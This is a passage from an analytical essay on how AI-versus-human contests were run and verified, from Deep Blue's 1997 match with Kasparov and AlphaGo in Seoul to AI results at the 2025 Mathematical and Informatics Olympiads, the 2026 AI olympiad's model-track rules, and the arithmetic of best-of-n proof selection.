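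The schedule made it harder to recover from such disappointments. US Chess lists the games on 3, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11 May, so the fifth and sixth fell on consecutive days. Kasparov believes the last game would have gone differently after a day's rest, which Deep Blue did not need. He had agreed to the dates before the match and counts this among his own mistakes.

The sixth game took less than an hour. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann Defence, an opening he rarely played. On his seventh move he advanced a pawn to attack a knight, and Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn to expose his king. Kasparov resigned after the machine's 19th move. Schaeffer and Plaat supposed that he had mixed up the order of two familiar moves. Kasparov, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, said he knew that the sacrifice was strong for White but expected the computer to retreat the knight, because machines did not give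 up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. That same day, Khodarkovsky called Kasparov's play a gamble, which supports Kasparov's account.

The gamble had some basis. Hsu recalled that after the match a chess master tried the same position against the commercial programs, and all of them lost with White. They won back a pawn at the first chance and gave up the attack. Deep Blue gave more weight to the danger to the black king and kept attacking.

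In 2009 Illescas told the magazine New in Chess that IBM's team had worked on this variation on the morning of the game. Kasparov had never played it before. *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009) summarises a letter to the magazine in which Kasparov argued that this could not be coincidence, suggesting that IBM had learned of his plans.

A more ordinary explanation is that the team already knew the position from a published game. Keene (1997) pointed out in the Spectator column *Blue funk* that Gennadi Timoshenko, once Kasparov's assistant, had reached the same position in October 1996 against a computer working with a human partner. Timoshenko published the game in a computer-chess journal in March 1997 and concluded that Black could defend. Hsu said in 2005, before the Illescas interview, that his team had examined the position about two months before the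 match, roughly when the article appeared. Kasparov had also used the first move of the Caro-Kann in the fourth game, so the team had good reason to look at the position again. Hsu and Benjamin both said the sacrifice had been in Deep Blue's stored openings for weeks. When Doggers wrote to Illescas about this, Illescas deferred to Benjamin, who "knew better about the Caro–Kann".

Keene was surprised that nobody in Kasparov's camp had read the article, which also contained an improvement on the line Kasparov chose. At least in this game, then, the better-prepared side won partly by using published material.

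### What happened to the logs

At the press conference after the match, Kasparov stopped short of accusing IBM directly. "I have no idea what's happening behind the curtain," he said. IBM denied any wrongdoing, and the team's manager, C.J. Tan, promised to publish the logs in journals soon. IBM eventually put them on its website, but only after retiring the machine.

Accounts differ on what Kasparov received and when. Hoekenga writes that IBM gave him the printouts the day after the match, and Benjamin also says he saw the logs at once. But in *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, an essay in Time later that month, Kasparov wrote that he still did not have "the complete printouts". He probably received some promptly and had to wait for the rest. A participant in another forum thread, *10th aniversery of deep blue win*, says that Thompson had a copy of the disputed log on the day of the protest. If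 so, anyone forging the log would have had only hours to do it.

According to Benjamin, the logs show that every move Deep Blue played was the one its search rated best just before it moved. Analysts who compared the logs with the games also found several large mistakes by the machine. Silver checked the disputed moment in the second game with three leading programs of 2015, and all three chose Deep Blue's pawn exchange. By their analysis, the queen move would also have kept a strong advantage if White had followed it with the same bishop move.

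None of this is complete proof. The logs came from IBM, which was under suspicion, and the programs of 2015 were far better than those of 1997, so the later programs' agreement shows only that the moves were good. The best test would have been to give Deep Blue the same positions again several times with outsiders watching, but IBM never did this. A machine that divides its search among hundreds of chips may not always pick the same move twice, but repeated trials would still have been very informative.

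Cheating could have helped IBM even if no grandmaster on its team was good enough to beat Kasparov, though some of the company's defenders argue that it would have been pointless for that reason. In a talk reported in ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* (2010), Kasparov said that a hint from a helper at one or two critical moments can decide a game. In 1996 he had rejected a winning move against Viswanathan Anand after long thought, and a program on an ordinary computer showed that it worked. Help of that kind was possible in New York, but there is no direct evidence that anyone gave it.

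Kasparov still stood by his suspicions in 2010, but he has since changed his mind. In *Deep Thinking* he wrote that he had always answered "I don't know" when people asked whether Deep Blue cheated, and that after twenty years "my answer is now 'no'". Schaeffer (2017), reviewing the book in *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*, was struck by how often Kasparov apologised for things he had said. Kasparov later complained to Doggers that all the bugs seemed to have worked in IBM's favour. But if the final position of the second game really was a draw, one of those bugs deprived Deep Blue of its chance to win that game outright.

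### The rematch that never took place

In his Time essay, Kasparov challenged IBM to a rematch of ten games over 20 days. He wanted an organiser other than IBM, and the logs of ten earlier games between Deep Blue and a neutral opponent. Tan had said after the last game that IBM would consider a third match. Later in May his colleague Joe Hoane was less encouraging, saying in Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch*, "There are a lot of great chess players." By October IBM had refused, and a spokesperson compared the win to climbing Mount Everest and said it was time to move on. Benjamin said IBM refused because it had nothing to gain from another match.

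Kasparov received one more offer, from Hsu, who left IBM in 1999, paid for the rights to the chess chip and wrote to Kasparov's agent about a new match. According to Hsu's open letter, quoted in the newspaper column *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), the agent was noncommittal for some time and finally wrote that Kasparov "does not want to be involved in any way". This is only Hsu's side of the exchange, but it complicates the usual story that only IBM stood in the way. A match in 2000 against a new machine still could not have shown how a prepared Kasparov would have done against the Deep Blue of 1997.

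Reports from 1997 don't fit well with the common claim that IBM dismantled Deep Blue immediately after the match. In May the team was still leaving open the possibility of a third match, and in October Keene wrote that IBM had retired the machine from chess and assigned it to analysing data on finance, investment and medicine. Kasparov said in 2010 that IBM had dismantled it "at the end of the match" and so "killed the only powerful witness". Benjamin agrees that IBM took it apart, but says the company wanted to use expensive equipment for something else.

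The accounts of dismantling and reassignment can both be true, because Deep Blue was a general-purpose IBM supercomputer with several hundred chess chips added, and IBM could remove the chips and put the rest to work. The evidence doesn't establish a date, but it doesn't support "immediately". Kasparov's underlying complaint is still sound, because the machine never played in public again and no outsider could test it.

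### Seoul in 2016

Lee Sedol knew even less about his opponent than Kasparov had. Kasparov had played six games against an earlier Deep Blue, whereas Lee had never faced AlphaGo and could study only its five published wins against Fan Hui. Those games were faster than his own would be, with one hour per player instead of two and final countdowns of 30 seconds instead of 60. Fan was also a much weaker player than Lee, and because AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning and not its margin, it could beat him without showing its full strength.

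The program then improved for five months. DeepMind later explained that it had enlarged the neural networks, trained them for longer and repeatedly retrained the network that judged positions on new games AlphaGo played against itself. DeepMind rated the Seoul version almost 600 Elo points above the one that beat Fan, which was the version Lee had studied. With that gap, the older version would be expected to win about three games in a hundred against the newer one.

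Other conditions were better than in New York. DeepMind said that it kept AlphaGo unchanged during the match, so only Lee could learn from one game to the next. DeepMind also had not trained the program specifically to beat him. The games took place on 9, 10, 12, 13 and 15 March, which gave him a day off before the last one. The match used Chinese rules, under which AlphaGo had trained. Lee was more used to Korean rules, but the difference rarely changes the result of a game.

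AlphaGo ran on Google's servers in the United States, and Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, placed its stones on the board in Seoul. Spectators could inspect the program no better than they could inspect Deep Blue. Like IBM, Google owned one of the players and put up the prize. But there is less reason to suspect hidden human help in this match, because in the second game AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. A secret adviser of their standard would have been unlikely to suggest it. Lee did not get a rematch either, but DeepMind let later versions play other professionals.

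### How much the conditions matter

Much of what Kasparov complained about is normal in top-level chess. Grandmasters employ assistants, prepare openings in secret and change their plans after a loss. Kasparov had his own advisers in New York. Three years later, Illescas helped Vladimir Kramnik take the world title from Kasparov in London, and that help did not invalidate the win. Kasparov had accepted similar arrangements in 1996, when he won, and conceded in Time that he had "accepted the conditions".

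A human challenger for the title normally reaches the champion by winning other matches and tournaments, which leaves a public record of games, so a human professional could hardly keep as much secret as IBM did. Schaeffer and Plaat observe that IBM bought its match instead of earning it. IBM also organised the match. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, supplied the officials, but IBM paid them. Schaeffer and Plaat questioned this arrangement but not the officials' integrity.

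Kasparov says Illescas has written that IBM replaced the guard outside Kasparov's rest room with a Russian speaker, who could understand what Kasparov said to his assistant. If true, this was spying, which goes well beyond normal preparation. But the allegation rests on the recollections of Illescas, who has already backed away from what he said about the sixth game.

Hsu saw the New York match as a contest between people in different roles, with Kasparov as the performer and IBM's team as the toolmakers. This seems the most accurate description. The team chose the openings, corrected faults between games and supplied much of the chess knowledge, while the machine chose the moves after its stored openings ended. In Seoul, the DeepMind team's part ended before the first game, so the result can be credited more clearly to the program.

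Only human help during the games would undermine the claim that a machine could beat a world champion in a match. The logs and Kasparov's own change of mind make such help unlikely. The claim holds despite secret preparation and overnight repairs, because a program that relies on a large opening library can still win the match.

The secrecy around Deep Blue and the changes made to it between games do more to weaken the claim that it was the stronger player. An estimate of strength should describe a fixed player against opponents who have had a fair chance to prepare, and the match met neither condition. Deep Blue's wins in the second and sixth games were real, but Kasparov resigned the second in a position that he could perhaps have drawn, and lost the sixth on a bet about how computers play. A few published Deep Blue games might have warned him against that bet. These concerns affect AlphaGo's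 result less, because the program stayed the same for all five games and Lee lost three of them before he found a way to beat it. The match did not show how he would have done after months of studying the version he faced.

Without a rematch, people could hold opinions about Deep Blue that the evidence didn't support. The former American champion Lev Alburt said that 100 grandmasters could beat it, and offered to bet $10,000 on one from outside the top 50. Chabris (1997), a chess editor, called it "one of the greatest chess players of all time". Alburt's view is hard to reconcile with six close games against the best player in the world, and six games against a man who had never seen the machine play are too little evidence for Chabris's. A few more matches against other grandmasters would have tested both opinions, and Kasparov had called for such matches on the day he lost.

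## Exam conditions, supervision and grading at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

IMO contestants work alone in a supervised hall with pen and paper, and they may ask the invigilators only about the wording of a problem. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran their models in private. Neither company reported having an outside observer like the expert who monitored Deep Blue's side of the match in New York. Almost all public information about the conditions comes from the two announcements and from online posts by the companies' researchers in the following days.

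### What the companies reported

*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei. According to Wei, the model worked under the same rules as the students, in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. He said three former IMO medallists graded each proof separately, and OpenAI finalized a score only when all three agreed. Wei did not name the graders or say whether they worked for OpenAI, which employs many former IMO contestants.

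Wei's colleague Noam Brown gave more details in posts quoted in the blog article *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). The model could work for hours, whereas OpenAI's earlier systems had taken seconds or minutes. It did not use retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and passes them to the model. OpenAI had trained it on carefully selected mathematical data, but Brown said the company had not built it for the olympiad.

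Luong and Lockhart reported that Google DeepMind kept to the same time limit and also gave its model the official problem descriptions. Willison adds that this model, too, had no tools or internet access. But DeepMind gave this version of Gemini extra training in theorem-proving, a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. The model also used "parallel thinking", exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before answering. DeepMind also mentioned "more thinking time" in a shorter summary, quoted in the same blog article as Brown's posts. Since the company kept to the 4.5 hours, this presumably means more time than its Deep Think mode normally gets.

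Some of this help resembles what students get from years of studying old solutions and from their coaches' tips. But students can't take their notes into the exam, and Luong and Lockhart did not say whether the model could consult the solutions during the test or had only learned from them beforehand. They also did not publish the hints. Their phrase "general hints and tips" suggests advice that would suit almost any olympiad problem, such as trying small cases first, rather than advice to use a particular method on a particular problem, which would give away part of the solution.

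OpenAI reported less help than Google DeepMind did, but it also said less about its methods in general, so the difference may partly reflect how much each company disclosed.

### The longer exam of 2024

The comparison with 2024 is much clearer. That year, people translated the problems by hand into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and then translated the proofs back. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, according to DeepMind's 2024 announcement, which Willison quotes. Students have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so three days is 48 times as long.

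Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an IMO gold medallist, called the 2024 result "great work" at the time. He also pointed out that it had required a lot of computing power per problem and human help with the translation.

The older result was easier to trust in one respect, because a computer had checked the formal proofs. People only had to check that the translated problems matched the originals and that the readable proofs matched the formal ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind switched to proofs in ordinary prose in 2025, which brought their conditions much closer to the students' but also made their results depend on human graders.

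Other companies kept to formal proofs in 2025. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, reports in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems and that ByteDance solved four. Their systems still needed days, and someone had to put the questions into a form they could handle. The AI results from the 2025 olympiad therefore came from quite different exam conditions.

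### Tao's altered olympiads

In July 2025 Tao warned against thinking of AI capability as a single quantity, so that a task is either within reach or not. What AI can do varies by several orders of magnitude, he wrote, depending on the resources and assistance it gets and on how people report the results. To illustrate this he imagined an ordinary IMO team of six students whose leader changes the format of the exam. The students still produce every solution themselves. The full list of changes appears in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*:

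- The students get several days for each problem. Alternatively, they get the usual 4.5 hours but spend them in an expensive machine that speeds up time, so that months or years pass for them.
- The leader rewrites the questions in a form that they find easier.
- They may use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks and the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together and tell each other about partial progress and dead ends.
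- The leader steers them towards promising approaches and steps in when someone spends too long on a bad one.
- All six hand their solutions to the leader, who submits only the best one for each problem.
- If nobody finds a good solution, the leader quietly withdraws the team, and no one learns that it took part.

Tao thought that students who might not always reach bronze under standard conditions could reliably reach gold with some of these changes. The table applies his list to the two 2025 entries. "No" means that the company said it did not make the change, which no outsider checked.

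| Change to the exam | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Days for each problem | No | No |
| Far more work packed into the same hours | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rewritten questions | No | No |
| Tools, reference works or internet | No | No tools or internet, but a collection of solutions, perhaps only in training |
| Teamwork | Unknown | Yes, in the form of parallel thinking |
| Steering by people | None reported | General hints beforehand, none reported during the exam |
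| Choosing the best of several answers | Unknown | Unknown, apart from parallel thinking |
| Quiet withdrawal | Possible | Possible |

By contrast, at least three of the changes applied in 2024: extra time, rewritten questions and a proof assistant.

The use of extra computing power is the hardest part to judge. A time limit restricts students' effort fairly well because people think at roughly similar speeds. It restricts a company much less, since the company can fit more work into 4.5 hours by using more processors. Both companies could therefore truthfully report that they kept to the students' time limit without readers knowing how much work their models had done.

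Parallel thinking raises a similar difficulty, because it lets the model pursue several approaches and combine the results, which is close to six students sharing their progress. The blog article's author replied that this is fair, because AI systems can also work this way outside the exam, and compared it to a person using many neurons at once. That is a good reply if the question is what the system can do for a user. But medals go to individuals, and a group's score is not much use for comparison with theirs. Riehl makes the same point about best-of-n selection, which she compares to several students working separately and then submitting the best of their answers.

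The option to withdraw raises the earlier worry about unpublished results. A little over two weeks before the exams, a participant in an online chat archived by the Lean community (2025) reported that DeepMind's AlphaProof team did not want to compete, reportedly because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. The participant acknowledged that this might be a bluff, and DeepMind did announce a result, though with a different system. Although the report is only hearsay, labs do have this incentive not to compete.

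OpenAI's model submitted no solution to the sixth problem. This is less of a concern because the IMO deducts no points for wrong answers, so leaving the problem blank could not have raised the score.

Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless someone other than the competing teams had chosen the test method. He would not comment on self-reported results whose method the company had not disclosed in advance, but said he was not criticising any particular result.

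The blog article accepts Tao's objections as valid but disputes their importance. It argues that 99.99% of high-school students would still almost always score zero if they had all of these advantages except proof assistants, internet searches and very strong hints. On this view, the conditions matter much more for comparing models than for judging whether AI can do this kind of mathematics at all.

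Most people could not solve a hard olympiad problem with any amount of extra time, so five correct proofs were a real achievement even if the models had worked in teams and very quickly. But Tao's example is about students good enough to represent their countries, and for them the conditions could make the difference between bronze and gold. The companies had announced gold-medal performance, and their models had only just reached the gold cutoff. His argument therefore weakens the comparison with medallists without casting doubt on the proofs.

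### How coordinators mark a proof

The models' scores also depend on the marking. Evan Chen, whose difficulty ratings appear earlier, was a coordinator for the third problem in 2025. He describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, a post on his blog under the name vEnhance (2025). The coordinators first attempt the problem themselves. Before seeing any student's work, they write a marking scheme that sets how many points each typical kind of partial progress is worth. After the exam, the coordinators and the leaders of the national teams read the scripts and meet to agree on each mark. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, while the coordinators try to treat every country alike.

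Chen read about 100 scripts for the third problem, in languages that included Mongolian and Persian. The marking scheme was harsh that year, and several times Chen had to call over the problem captain, who was in charge of marking that problem, to confirm this to a leader. The coordinators had not anticipated some cases, such as a final answer that was too low because of a small, fixable slip in an otherwise sound calculation.

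Most of this grading procedure exists to settle partial credit. A complete and correct proof earns seven points whether or not a leader argues for it, so competent graders should recognise one without the official marking scheme. The scheme matters when a proof has a small flaw. The three medallists who graded for OpenAI presumably did not have it, since the IMO treats it as confidential, and they had no other scripts on the same problem for comparison. Even a small disagreement over marks would have mattered, because the model had none to spare.

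### The dispute over "official" grading

Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" Google DeepMind's results by the same criteria as the students' work. They quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the score of 35 out of 42 and said that graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Davies (2025) reported for Euronews that only Google had entered the competition.

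The IMO described the arrangement more modestly, in terms that don't sound much like an entry in the competition. In its closing statement, quoted in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, the IMO said it had invited a selection of AI companies to a fringe event, where they presented their latest work to students. The companies had also "privately tested closed-source AI models on this year's problems".

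Some of those who marked the students' papers objected more strongly. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader recalled that employees of an AI company approached graders with laptops at the dinner after the closing ceremony and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Another coordinator described similar scenes at the closing party and doubted that such requests could count as verification. The volunteer grader called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from submitting work through the IMO's official channels.

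The blog post does not name the company with the laptops. It may have been Google DeepMind, but several other companies were also testing models. It was not OpenAI, which had already announced its result. Dolinar's statement is some evidence for DeepMind's score, since the president of the IMO would hardly have confirmed a score that he did not accept. But outsiders can't tell how the coordinators reached it, because nobody has published how many of them read each proof, whether they used the marking scheme, or whether anyone compared the marks with those of similar student scripts. The public evidence supports describing the score as "confirmed by the IMO", but not as "graded in the same way as the students".

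Dolinar also cautioned that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", as Scientific American quotes him. His examples were the amount of computing power, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. An AFP report on SpaceDaily carried the same warning. Luong and Lockhart similarly noted at the end of their announcement that the IMO's review covered the submitted answers but not the system or process that had produced them.

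Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and another former gold medallist, objected that the companies had set and marked their own homework. The IMO wrote the problems, so "set" is unfair if taken literally, but each company chose the conditions its own model worked under. "Marked" is accurate for OpenAI but only partly accurate for Google DeepMind. As a remedy, the volunteer grader proposed a controlled test with publicly stated conditions chosen by someone outside the companies.

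### What readers could check for themselves

The companies could answer part of Buzzard's objection by pointing to the proofs they both published. Unlike with most evidence, a reader who follows every step of a proof need not trust its author or its grader. Dolinar likewise said that a correct proof is valid whoever wrote it, according to Particle News' *Google and OpenAI claim unofficial gold at math olympiad prompting benchmarking debate*. Epoch AI's analyst found all five proofs from each model complete. If OpenAI's medallists had graded too generously, thousands of mathematically trained readers had the chance to find the gap.

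Some readers criticized the writing in OpenAI's proofs. Ernest Davis, who once placed sixth in the American olympiad, thought Google DeepMind's proofs could go into a textbook with little editing, but OpenAI's reminded him of an informal talk by someone with little practice who keeps muttering reassurances. Colin Fraser compared the two companies' proofs of one problem and found OpenAI's impenetrable. IMO graders would still have had to give full marks to a badly written proof if it was correct. The odd style is also slight evidence that no person secretly wrote or polished OpenAI's proofs, since a human helper would probably have written more clearly.

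Chen was impressed by the progress since 2024 but thought comparing medals was more distracting than helpful. He advised his readers to work through the problems and solutions instead. This is good advice for people who can follow the proofs, and working through them largely settles whether the five solutions were right.

Readers can't tell from a proof how long the model took to produce it, how many attempts failed first, or whether a person suggested the key idea. IBM eventually published Deep Blue's logs, which let outsiders compare the machine's calculations with its moves. The two AI companies' announcements contained no comparable record of the prompts and intermediate work. Neither Tao nor the graders accused either company of secret human help, and a company with thousands of employees would have taken a considerable risk by lying about it. The claim that AI models solved the problems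 therefore rests on checkable proofs and on a believable but unchecked statement that the models wrote them unaided.

### The timing of OpenAI's announcement

Critics of OpenAI were at least as angry about its timing as about its grading. The company announced its result on 19 July at about 1 a.m. in California, or 6 p.m. on the Sunshine Coast. According to the volunteer grader, the students had received their medals less than an hour before. The grader thought they deserved the attention to themselves for much longer, and blamed the announcement for other companies' rush to publish.

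*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, as saying that the companies cooperating with the IMO met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote that his company had respected the IMO board's original request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. DeepMind announced its result on 21 July, a week before the date Samin gave, and Hassabis said it had permission. In the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a coordinator for the sixth problem called OpenAI's conduct "rude and inappropriate".

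Brown gave a different account. About two months before the olympiad, the IMO had emailed OpenAI about a version of the contest with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and Brown said that nobody had offered it a version that used those. Before publishing, he spoke to an IMO board member, who asked him to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI did so, and Willison quotes Brown as saying that "at no point did anyone request that we announce later than that".

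Both accounts can be true if the 28 July agreement covered only the companies that had attended the meeting. A participant in the forum thread had heard from a friend that OpenAI published before the closing ceremony. That appears to be wrong, because Brown and the volunteer grader, who had no reason to protect OpenAI, both said the announcement came after the students got their medals.

OpenAI apparently broke no promise. Samin also quoted someone involved in the arrangements who expected that OpenAI could have joined the meeting if it had contacted the IMO and asked to cooperate. The timing has little bearing on how good the model was, but OpenAI's decision to act without the IMO matters because its proofs lacked even the disputed form of official confirmation that Google DeepMind's received.

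### Rules at the 2025 informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students, took place in Bolivia shortly after the 2025 IMO, and its organisers had to deal with the same companies. According to the minutes of its governing committee, IOI (2025), one member warned the others about the "immense backlash" at the IMO over the lack of transparency and advance notice. One AI company was due to compete onsite and two online, and none had signed an agreement. The committee drafted rules only days before the contest.

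IOI staff would check onsite entries for such things as internet access, while online entries relied on what the committee called the "honour system". In describing their results, companies with onsite entries could say that IOI staff had verified that there was no meaningful human interaction, but those with online entries had to state that nobody had verified or supervised this. All of them could say that they had followed the students' limits on time and submissions, and the IOI asked each for a detailed account of any human involvement. No company could publish until a week after the closing ceremony, and the IOI had to approve the wording.

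With these rules, readers would have known which parts of a result someone had checked, although the rules did not make online entries trustworthy. At the IMO, readers had to work out which parts had been checked from a footnote and a series of social media posts.

OpenAI entered the programming contest online. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that its system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, under the same limits of five hours and 50 submissions. OpenAI used several models, mainly the one from the IMO, unchanged, and added a simple scaffold, a program that chose which of their solutions to submit. A computer tested the submitted code, so lenient grading was not a concern. As at the IMO, no one supervised the system to confirm the claim that no person had helped.

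The organisers had some reservations about their own arrangements. The treasurer told the committee that AI companies were paying substantial sums under private sponsorship agreements, and the committee planned to apologise to the national delegations for its lack of openness. Delegates favoured an AI competition by 32 to 1 in a straw poll, but they pushed strongly for onsite entries only. The scientific committee also recommended that the IOI officially accept only onsite results, to rule out hidden human help and leaked problems.

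By February 2026, the IOI's president wanted to hold an AI contest in a "more proper and formal way than in 2025", according to the IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026). The secretary pointed out that the committee had not yet agreed to hold one, and the committee set up a working group.

### The 2026 AI olympiad's track for models

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), in which school students build machine-learning systems, wrote much fuller rules for its 2026 contest in Kazakhstan. It created a separate competition for AI models, with three problems in each of two six-hour sessions. About a month before the contest, IOAI (2026) set out conditions that cover most of the changes on Tao's list.

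A person may start the model, watch its output and restart a service that fails, but may not correct or improve an answer. The organisers supply both the opening instruction and the one for restarting a model that has stopped, according to IOAI's *AI Model Track*, a page of questions and answers for entrants. Tools, internet access and teams of cooperating models are allowed, but the company must declare them, along with any prompts and scaffolding that people wrote in advance. Each entry may make up to 50 submissions per problem, so choosing among several answers is part of the contest.

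Companies may not withdraw after taking part. A company with a poor score has 48 hours to decide whether to appear on the leaderboard under a pseudonym, but using one makes it ineligible for a medal. The pseudonym protects the company's reputation, but the score still counts in the ranking, so readers can see how many entries did badly.

The IOAI did not require entrants to compete onsite, as the IOI's delegates had wanted. Each company runs its model on its own hardware, of any size, and only the submitted code runs on a standard machine for scoring. To support its score, a company gives the jury a confidential, timestamped record of all the model's inputs and outputs. A dishonest company could still alter that record, though forging hours of consistent output would be harder than leaving something out of a press release. The jury may include one representative from each competing organisation.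 The rules do not limit how much effort goes into a score, but companies are expected to publish their running time, costs in dollars and the amount of text their models processed so that readers can see it.

The IOAI ranks the models against one another and keeps them out of the students' rankings. Only the organisers may compare them with the students. Awards are restricted to models that the public can use or download, so that the jury can reproduce the results independently. A company may enter one unreleased model, which is ranked but cannot win a medal. Both gold-medal models of July 2025 would have counted as unreleased, since OpenAI did not plan to release its experimental system for several months and Google DeepMind had not yet given its version even to outside testers.

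## How many attempts were made and which were reported

An olympiad contestant hands in one solution to each problem, and the two AI companies did the same in July 2025, which is partly why Epoch AI praised the models' reliability. But many attempts can precede a single submission. A student may fill ten sheets with failed ideas before writing out the one that works, and a company can have its model write and discard thousands of proofs before anyone outside the company sees one.

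### Four meanings of "attempt"

People use the word for at least four different things:

- An answer sampled inside one run. The system writes many candidate proofs, or parts of proofs, and discards most of them by itself.
- A run of the whole system. Someone starts the system on a problem, lets it finish, and may then start it again.
- A submission. Someone hands a proof to the graders for marking.
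- A contest or a system. A company tries several competitions, or several models on the same competition, and then decides which result to announce.

In chess and Go, the search within one attempt is easy to distinguish from repeated attempts. Deep Blue rejected nearly every move it considered, but each game was a single attempt because IBM could not restart a game against Kasparov that was going badly. In an exam taken in private, no opponent is there to object to a restart. A company could run its system five times and submit the best results, and the graders would still see one proof per problem.

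### What 32 tries are worth

Suppose a model writes a correct proof of a certain problem 5% of the time. If a best-of-n system makes 32 independent tries, the chance that they all fail is 0.95³², or about 19%, so the chance that at least one proof is correct is about 81%. The system still has to pick a correct proof from the 32, so its chance of submitting one is at most 81%.

Suppose the model checks its own proofs, accepting 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. On average, the 32 tries include 1.6 correct proofs, of which the checker accepts 1.44, and 30.4 wrong ones, of which it accepts 3.04. If the system submits one accepted proof at random, the submission is correct about 32% of the time, which is much better than 5% but far short of 81%.

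More tries would not help. A thousand tries would almost certainly produce a correct proof, but the checker would still accept about two wrong proofs for every correct one. Only a stricter checker improves the odds of submitting a correct proof, as the table shows for 32 tries. Where the two percentages add up to less than 100%, the checker sometimes accepts no proof, so the system submits nothing.

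| Checker | Submits a correct proof | Submits a wrong proof |
|---|---|---|
| None (one proof picked at random) | 5% | 95% |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong proofs | 32% | 67% |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 1% of wrong proofs | 69% | 15% |
| Accepts 90% and 10%, but a proof must pass five separate checks | 62% | Under 0.1% |
| Perfect | 81% | 0% |

Requiring a proof to pass all five checks rejects about four in ten correct proofs, but also nearly all wrong ones. With this checker, extra attempts do help, and a hundred would raise the chance of a correct submission to 95%. The calculation assumes the five checks are independent, which is optimistic when the same model performs them all. If just 1% of wrong proofs contain an error the model always misses, about a quarter of the proofs that pass all five checks will be wrong.

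How much best-of-n helps therefore depends on selection, which is a separate ability from writing proofs. A model that seldom writes a correct proof but reliably recognises one can score well with enough tries, while extra tries don't help a model that cannot tell its good proofs from its bad ones.

### MathArena's test of public models

The best public figures on selection at the 2025 olympiad come from *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and then chose one by judging them in pairs in a knockout tournament. It did this four times for each of the six problems, so its 24 final answers came from 768 proofs. Two judges independently marked each answer without knowing which model had written it. They used a marking scheme that MathArena's graders had designed to resemble the official one, and each model's score was its average over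 the four answers to each problem.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the five models in the original test, with 13.3 points out of 42, but a bronze medal required 19. GPT-5 later scored 16, but OpenAI released it after the olympiad, so its training data could have included the problems.

One pass through the six problems cost about $108 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $54 with GPT-5. Grok 4 was the most expensive at $132 and scored 5 points, one fewer than o4-mini, which cost $26. Many of Grok 4's initial responses gave a final answer with little or no explanation, and selecting the best of 32 such responses cannot produce a proof.

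One of the judges also looked through some of the models' proofs from before selection. Many were very weak, and the judge estimated that without selection, scores would have dropped below 10%, or about four points. If so, choosing from 32 proofs at least tripled Gemini's score. The judge noticed that some rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the selected ones but contained more factual errors, so the models were apparently not just picking the best-written text.

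Accounts of this test disagree about whether any model fully solved a problem. Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American that none of the five models produced a completely correct solution, while Epoch AI credited Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving the third problem. Riehl may have been referring to average scores, since no model averaged a full 7 points on any problem. Gemini averaged 5.0 out of 7 on the third problem, which could reflect four flawed answers or a mix of perfect and poor ones. Epoch AI used the best of the four answers, so Gemini probably solved the problem at least once, in which case Riehl's statement is true only of the averages.

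The evidence is clearer for GPT-5. It averaged 6.8 on the fifth problem, so if the judges gave whole-number marks, at least two of its four answers must have received full marks from both judges.

The best of four answers is enough to show that a system can solve a problem at all, but an estimate of its strength should use the average of all four. Readers can rarely tell from a headline which of the two figures it gives.

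### Five solutions from the same model

Within days of the gold-medal announcements, Huang and Yang reported that they had obtained correct solutions to the same five problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that averaged 13 points in MathArena's test. They built a scaffold around the model without training it further. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes the scaffold in full, including the instructions they gave the model.

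The model first writes a solution and then reviews and improves it. The review matters because Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) to reason about one request, and the first draft almost always used them all. The same model, given different instructions, then grades the solution line by line and lists every serious error and every gap in the argument. After an optional pass to remove mistaken complaints from the list, the model corrects the solution and grades it again. The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times, and abandons it if major faults keep appearing.

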